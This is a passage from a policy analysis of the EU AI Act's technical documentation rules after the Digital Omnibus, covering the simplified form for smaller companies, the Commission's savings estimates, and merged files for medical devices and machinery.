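The governance officer then interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the software's architecture with them. The diagrams showed the system among its users and neighbouring systems, its main building blocks, and the inner structure of the most important blocks. The work took about eight hours and covered part of point 2 of Annex IV. The developers said the documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance, and they worried about having to keep it current. Two of their colleagues also spent about 32 hours installing a logging tool to comply with the Act, but the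 team wanted this tool anyway because it helps trace errors that customers report.

The April 2026 study reports that the simplified form was still missing 20 months after the Act's enactment. It cites Article 11(2) for the form, but the correct provision is Article 11(1). Article 11(2) covers products under EU safety law. The error does not affect the researchers' main point that a small company may waste money on full documentation if the form later requires a different structure. That risk seems low for the diagrams, at least. Annex IV expressly requires a description of the architecture, so a form that follows Annex IV will need one too.

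The developers' verdict is weaker evidence against documentation than it sounds. People who built a system are the least likely to need a diagram of it, and the study didn't ask assessors, who are the file's intended readers. It also covers only one company, which had no legal duty to document anything. The developers' resentment is still understandable, since seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources.

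### Who must accept it

Article 11(1) obliges notified bodies to accept the form in a conformity assessment, but they need not accept the evidence in it as sufficient. Under Annex VII, a notified body that examines technical documentation may ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and it can refuse a certificate if the system does not meet the requirements.

For most Annex III systems, the obligation on notified bodies to accept the form has no practical effect. According to recital 43 of the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve notified bodies. Providers of the others assess themselves. The first outsider to read the Lyon vendor's form may therefore be a market surveillance authority, perhaps years after the first sale, and Article 11 does not expressly require that authority to accept it.

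An authority could hardly reject documentation just because it uses the simplified form. The right to simplify comes from a separate sentence that applies regardless of who does the assessment, and a vendor cannot break the law merely by using a form the law requires. If only notified bodies had to accept the form, it would be useless to nearly every company in employment, education or credit scoring.

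The authority can still find that the contents do not demonstrate compliance. Suppose the form has one line for error rates, and the vendor enters 11.3% for applicants aged 55 and over. The form may require no more than that, but the vendor still needs to keep the test data behind the figure in case the authority demands them. A provider that keeps only the completed form takes a considerable risk. The Omnibus could have removed any doubt about the format by adding an explicit sentence about market surveillance authorities.

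### EUR 2,000 per company

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, estimates that the extension to SMCs would save EUR 2.5 million a year. It starts from the original impact assessment's figure of EUR 8,000 per high-risk system for documentation, traceability and the provision of information. It assumes that relief cuts this cost by 25%, or EUR 2,000, and multiplies that saving by 1,250 companies.

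The Commission's number of companies does not follow from the method it describes. The Commission starts with 38,000 SMCs and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect 10% of the developers. That gives about 520 companies and a saving of roughly EUR 1 million. Without the 41% step, the result is about 1,270 companies, so the Commission may have forgotten that step.

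The 25% estimate is no better supported. The Commission calls it conservative but cites no measurement, and none was possible because the duty did not yet apply and the form did not exist. The calculation also leaves out SMEs, which already had the right to simplify their documentation, and how much the form will save them is unknown.

The press reported much larger savings. Computer Weekly reported at least EUR 225 million a year from simplifying the Act for smaller businesses, "including technical documentation requirements", and Eunews (2025) also linked the savings to documentation. Most of this total appears to come instead from relaxing the duty to train staff in AI, which the working document estimates would save EUR 222.75 million. Adding the EUR 2.5 million for SMCs gives almost exactly the reported total, so the relief for SMCs would account for about 1% of it.

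In *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Jacques Delors Centre called the Commission's estimates of savings from the whole package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warned that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

### Should size matter?

Recital 6 of the Omnibus justifies the extension on the grounds that companies that have just outgrown the SME definition tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs, but face similar administrative burdens. Without relief, they would suddenly come under the rules for large enterprises. Two industry associations, both representing companies that stand to benefit, support relief. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, argued that many growing firms have resources as limited as those of SMEs, and that an abrupt move to full obligations can discourage them from expanding in the EU. The German AI Association,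 in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, welcomed relief for start-ups, SMEs and SMCs, but said the effect of some of the proposals would depend on implementation.

The argument about growth is sound for the Act as a whole but weak for this measure. The Rotterdam vendor would save EUR 2,000 on a turnover of EUR 160 million, which is unlikely to affect whether it hires or expands. The extension also only raises the staff limit from 250 to 750, so a growing company still meets the same problem, though later and with more money to deal with it.

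A more basic objection is that a system isn't less risky because a small company made it. The Lyon vendor has 45 employees, but if three supermarket chains buy its tool, the tool may rank hundreds of thousands of applicants a year. Rejection harms an applicant just as much when the vendor is small. A small vendor may even need closer scrutiny, since it is less likely to have a lawyer or a separate testing team.

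The Omnibus partly accepts this. Article 17(2) lets providers fit their quality management to their size, provided they keep the rigour and protection needed for compliance. Only SMEs without partner or linked enterprises may use the simplified quality management in Article 63, so the Rotterdam vendor can use the documentation form but not the simplified quality management. Applicants lose little as long as the form covers every element and the vendor keeps its evidence. If the form dropped elements, the objection would be much stronger, because an authority could miss a problem that full documentation would have revealed.

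The opposite complaint is that the simplified form provides little relief, because the vendor still has to do the same tests and manage the same risks, and saves only some writing. The Commission's consultation partly supports this view. Many SMEs asked for support tools, subsidised conformity assessments, guidance and simpler compliance, and did not necessarily want the law changed.

A good form could provide some of that guidance. Annex IV requires the Lyon vendor to describe its training data but doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so a company without a compliance department may write far too much or too little. A form that included a completed example for recruitment software and explained how much detail each field needs would remove much of that guesswork. A form that only put the nine points of Annex IV into boxes would add no guidance, and the vendor would still have to use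 it.

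## One set of documentation for products under EU safety law

Many products that contain AI already need a technical file under EU safety law. For these products, Article 11(2) requires "a single set of technical documentation" containing everything required by both Article 11(1) and the product law. The rule applies to products covered by the eleven laws now listed in Annex I, Section A, which include those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices.

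Software that marks possible fractures on X-rays for emergency doctors, for example, informs a diagnosis. The Medical Devices Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, therefore places it in at least risk class IIa. Devices in that class or above require the involvement of a notified body, which makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* lists scan-analysing software and AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump as typical cases. Simple class I devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside the high-risk category. If a pump maker buys AI from another company and sells it as part of its own pump, Article 25(3) treats the pump maker as the provider, so it must compile the technical documentation.

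Article 8(2) lets the provider build the AI Act's tests, reports and documentation into the procedures it already follows under the product law. The main official guidance is MDCG (2025), a non-binding set of questions and answers that two groups of member state representatives, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, endorsed in June 2025. It strongly encourages manufacturers to use this option, but adds that a medical device must still comply fully with both laws.

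### The X-ray software's file

Annexes II and III of the Medical Devices Regulation list what the technical documentation must contain. For the X-ray software, these requirements compare with Annex IV of the AI Act roughly as follows.

| Subject | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act, Annex IV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Purpose, patients, contraindications, risk class, earlier generations | Purpose, version, hardware, user interface | Mostly overlaps |
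| Instructions for use | Label and instructions | Instructions for the deployer | Overlaps, with extra content on accuracy and oversight |
| Software design | Architecture, development process | Architecture, assumptions, trade-offs, computing resources | Partly new |
| Training data | No separate entry | Origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | New |
| Performance | Software validation, clinical evaluation | Test reports, accuracy for particular groups, choice of metrics | Partly overlaps |
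| Human oversight | Only through usability and risk controls | Assessment of the measures needed | Largely new |
| Risk management | Health and safety, weighed against medical benefit | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Wider |
| Clinical benefit | Clinical evaluation report | No entry | Device law only |
| After the sale | Surveillance plan, clinical follow-up | Monitoring plan | One plan can serve both |

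Suppose the software finds 94% of fractures overall but only 86% in patients over 80. The clinical evaluation has to cover the patients the company intends the software for, so a competent evaluation should reveal the gap even without the AI Act. Annex IV requires the company to describe its training data, and that description might show that only 3% of the images came from people over 80. An assessor who reads both the evaluation and the description knows the weakness and its likely cause.

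The two laws also set different periods for keeping the file. Under Article 18 of the AI Act, the provider must keep it for ten years after placing the system on the market. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the period is at least ten years after the sale of the last device covered by the declaration of conformity, or at least 15 years for implants. If the company sells the software from 2029 to 2034 under one declaration, the AI Act's period for the first copy ends in 2039 and the Medical Devices Regulation's period ends in 2044. The company should keep the whole file until 2044, since splitting it again would have no benefit.

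A retraining plan under the AI Act does not exempt a manufacturer from the device law's own rules on which changes it must report to its notified body. In June 2025, international regulators were still working on guidance for such plans in medical devices, and MDCG expected that work to form the basis of EU guidance.

The Omnibus confirmed that, under certain conditions, a system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, so the X-ray company has to show in its technical documentation that its system meets the AI Act's requirements.

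An SME or SMC may use the simplified form for the Annex IV part of the file once the form exists, but the part required by the device law stays at full length. It is unclear how a compulsory form would fit into a single integrated file. It would help if the Commission designed the form so that a manufacturer can insert it as a chapter and refer to the rest of the file.

### Who reads the merged file

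Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the product's existing conformity assessment. The X-ray company therefore goes through one procedure, and its notified body checks the Section 2 requirements along with the medical ones. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the body can also ask for the training data and, as a last resort, examine the trained model.

The notified body may not read this file before the company starts selling, however. BSI's *MDR Documentation Submission* (2025), guidance from a large notified body, says that devices from class IIa upwards generally need their technical documentation assessed. But for class IIa, the device law requires the body to examine only a representative sample, at least one device from each category, before it issues a certificate. MDCG confirms that the same sampling applies to the AI part. A company with three imaging products in the same category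 could get its certificate after the body has examined only one product's file.

The Omnibus allows notified bodies already designated under a Section A law to assess compliance with the AI requirements, provided their competence to do so has been checked. It requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would expire about six months before the documentation duty begins for the X-ray software. Article 43(3) itself gives only the deadline for applying, so it is uncertain whether a body with a pending application could assess the software in August 2028. A manufacturer should ask its notified body now whether it intends to apply.

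Some Section A laws, including the one on toys, let manufacturers do without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards in full. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. The Omnibus stresses that the presence of AI does not by itself make a notified body mandatory. But no harmonised standard covers the Section 2 requirements yet, so the option is mostly theoretical for now.

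### The forklift

Until July 2026, a forklift with AI emergency braking would have been treated the same way as the X-ray software. The Omnibus then moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A to Section B. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply to Section B products, mainly the classification rule, a rule on real-world testing and the final provisions, and Article 11 is not one of them. The forklift maker still has to write technical documentation, but under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027.

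In recital 42, the legislators give three reasons: applying both regulations might lead to overlaps, the machinery sector has a specific nature, and its rules needed simplifying. They also insist on a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The Commission must therefore adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the relevant parts of Section 2 and of Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

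Section 2 includes Article 11, but the Commission can't simply copy Annex IV into the Machinery Regulation. That regulation lists the contents of its technical documentation in a separate annex, which the Omnibus gave the Commission no power to amend. The Commission could add a documentation duty to the regulation's Annex III. Even without that duty, the forklift maker's file has to show how the machine meets Annex III, so if the Commission added a requirement on training data there, the file would have to include evidence about that data. Whether the file would be as detailed as Annex IV requires depends on how the Commission words the new requirements.

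Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object to the whole arrangement in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift that fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that it is unclear how fully its safeguards will carry over to the Machinery Regulation, and that the move leaves workers in limbo for two years.

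This gap matters less than it may seem, because the AI Act's requirements for Annex I products start on 2 August 2028, and a forklift that had stayed in Section A would not have had to meet them earlier. The Machinery Regulation also has some requirements relevant to AI. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. Where sensor data control safety functions, the regulation's documentation annex requires a description of the data, development and testing. But the recorded data are for authorities, so they would not help the driver or a safety representative. A braking model that stops learning before delivery may also not count as self-evolving.

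The unions' worry about the transfer itself is stronger. The Omnibus contains no fallback if the Commission is late, whereas the AI Act's own requirements start automatically for Section A products. Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by two more, so the Commission would need to notify them by early April 2028 to be safe. Manufacturers would need the text long before then. Ståhl and Romani reported in August 2026 that the Commission had launched the amendment.

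Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace one that is missing from the law.

### When a product is on both lists

The X-ray company might add a function that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Annex III lists emergency patient triage among its sensitive uses, so the software would be high-risk under Annex III as well as through the product law. The Omnibus clarified that the provider follows the procedure in the product law in such cases. The company therefore needs its notified body, whereas most Annex III providers assess themselves. It still writes a single set of documentation.

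The Omnibus did not settle whether the duty then starts on the Annex III date, 2 December 2027, or on the Annex I date eight months later. MDCG says that Annex I alone should prevail for a device on both lists, but that answer is about conformity assessment. The wording on dates does not exempt an Annex III system because it is also a medical device. A company that plans to launch triage software in early 2028 should have the file ready for the earlier date or get a clear answer from its authority.

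### Relief due in August 2027

New Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for products under Section A. It may do so only where the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and only if the AI Act's overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Article 11. It must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 naming the systems, the requirements and the conditions. No draft appears to be public as of early December 2026.

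For the X-ray software, the Commission could plausibly accept the device law's surveillance plan in place of the monitoring plan in Annex IV, or its longer retention period in place of the one in Article 18. The entries on training data would be much harder to drop, because the device law has no equivalent. Limiting Article 11 alone would also save less work than it seems, because the company would still have to govern its data under Article 10 and would want proof that it had. Limiting Article 10 would save more, since the technical documentation has to demonstrate compliance only with requirements that apply.

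If the Commission uses all its time and Parliament and Council take the full six months available to object, manufacturers might not know until February 2028 which parts of the file they can leave out. The duty starts that August.

Guidelines on how to combine the AI Act with Section A laws are due on 1 August 2027, one day before the deadline for the delegated acts. They must cover Article 8(2) and the matching rules on risk and quality management. A worked example of a merged file would be the most useful addition, because MDCG confirms that there should be a single set of documentation but doesn't show how to organise it.

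The Omnibus also amended Article 40(2), which now requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for standards, or similar documents, that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. According to Recital 21, one aim is to reduce duplicate testing and documentation, and the joint standards should build on the harmonised standards published under the AI Act. Most of those harmonised standards don't exist yet. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but the Omnibus sets no deadline for the resulting documents.

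### Is it duplicated paperwork?

The medical device industry thinks these measures do not go far enough. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker already has to prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the association argues that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat the process without adding a meaningful safety check. DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, complains more generally in its *Q&A* (2026) that Section A products have to comply with two frameworks in parallel.

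The AI Act does not create a separate pathway for such software. BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter from groups representing consumers, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and others, points out that Articles 11(2) and 43(3) provide for one file and one assessment. Recital 37 of the Omnibus states that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and so complements the product laws without duplicating them.

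That last claim is oversimplified. In the X-ray file, the description, the instructions and much of the testing serve both laws, and the company has to check the same test report against two sets of legal terms. The device part is also large. Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), which explains what Europe's notified bodies for medical devices want to receive, runs to 92 pages. The industry is right that the AI Act adds work, but most of it comes from the entries on training data and human oversight, which are the hardest to call duplication because the device law lacks them.

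The industry would prefer to move medical devices to Section B, like the forklift. Parliament voted for this on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network, but the final Omnibus left medical devices in Section A. The move could still happen through a revision of the medical device laws that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) explains that the revision responds to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. One clause would move the device laws to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only where a further Commission act required it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

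BEUC and the other signatories want the clause deleted. They argue that some protections, such as the duties of deployers, have no basis in device law and that others would inevitably get weaker when moved there. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, whose members earn money from inspections, also warned against taking devices out of the Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

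Moving devices to Section B would save much paperwork only if the Commission carried over just some of the requirements in Section 2. If it carried over all of them, the X-ray company would have to produce nearly the same evidence under a different heading. Carrying over much less would reduce the paperwork, but an assessor could then learn less about the training data.

RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The internal market committee's draft opinion rejected the move to Section B, according to BEUC. Parliament is to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the Council must also agree before the revision can take effect. Until then, the X-ray company has to prepare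 for Article 11(2). Either way, it should record where its images came from and who labelled them while it still can, because MDCG already expects manufacturers to show that their training data represent their intended patients.
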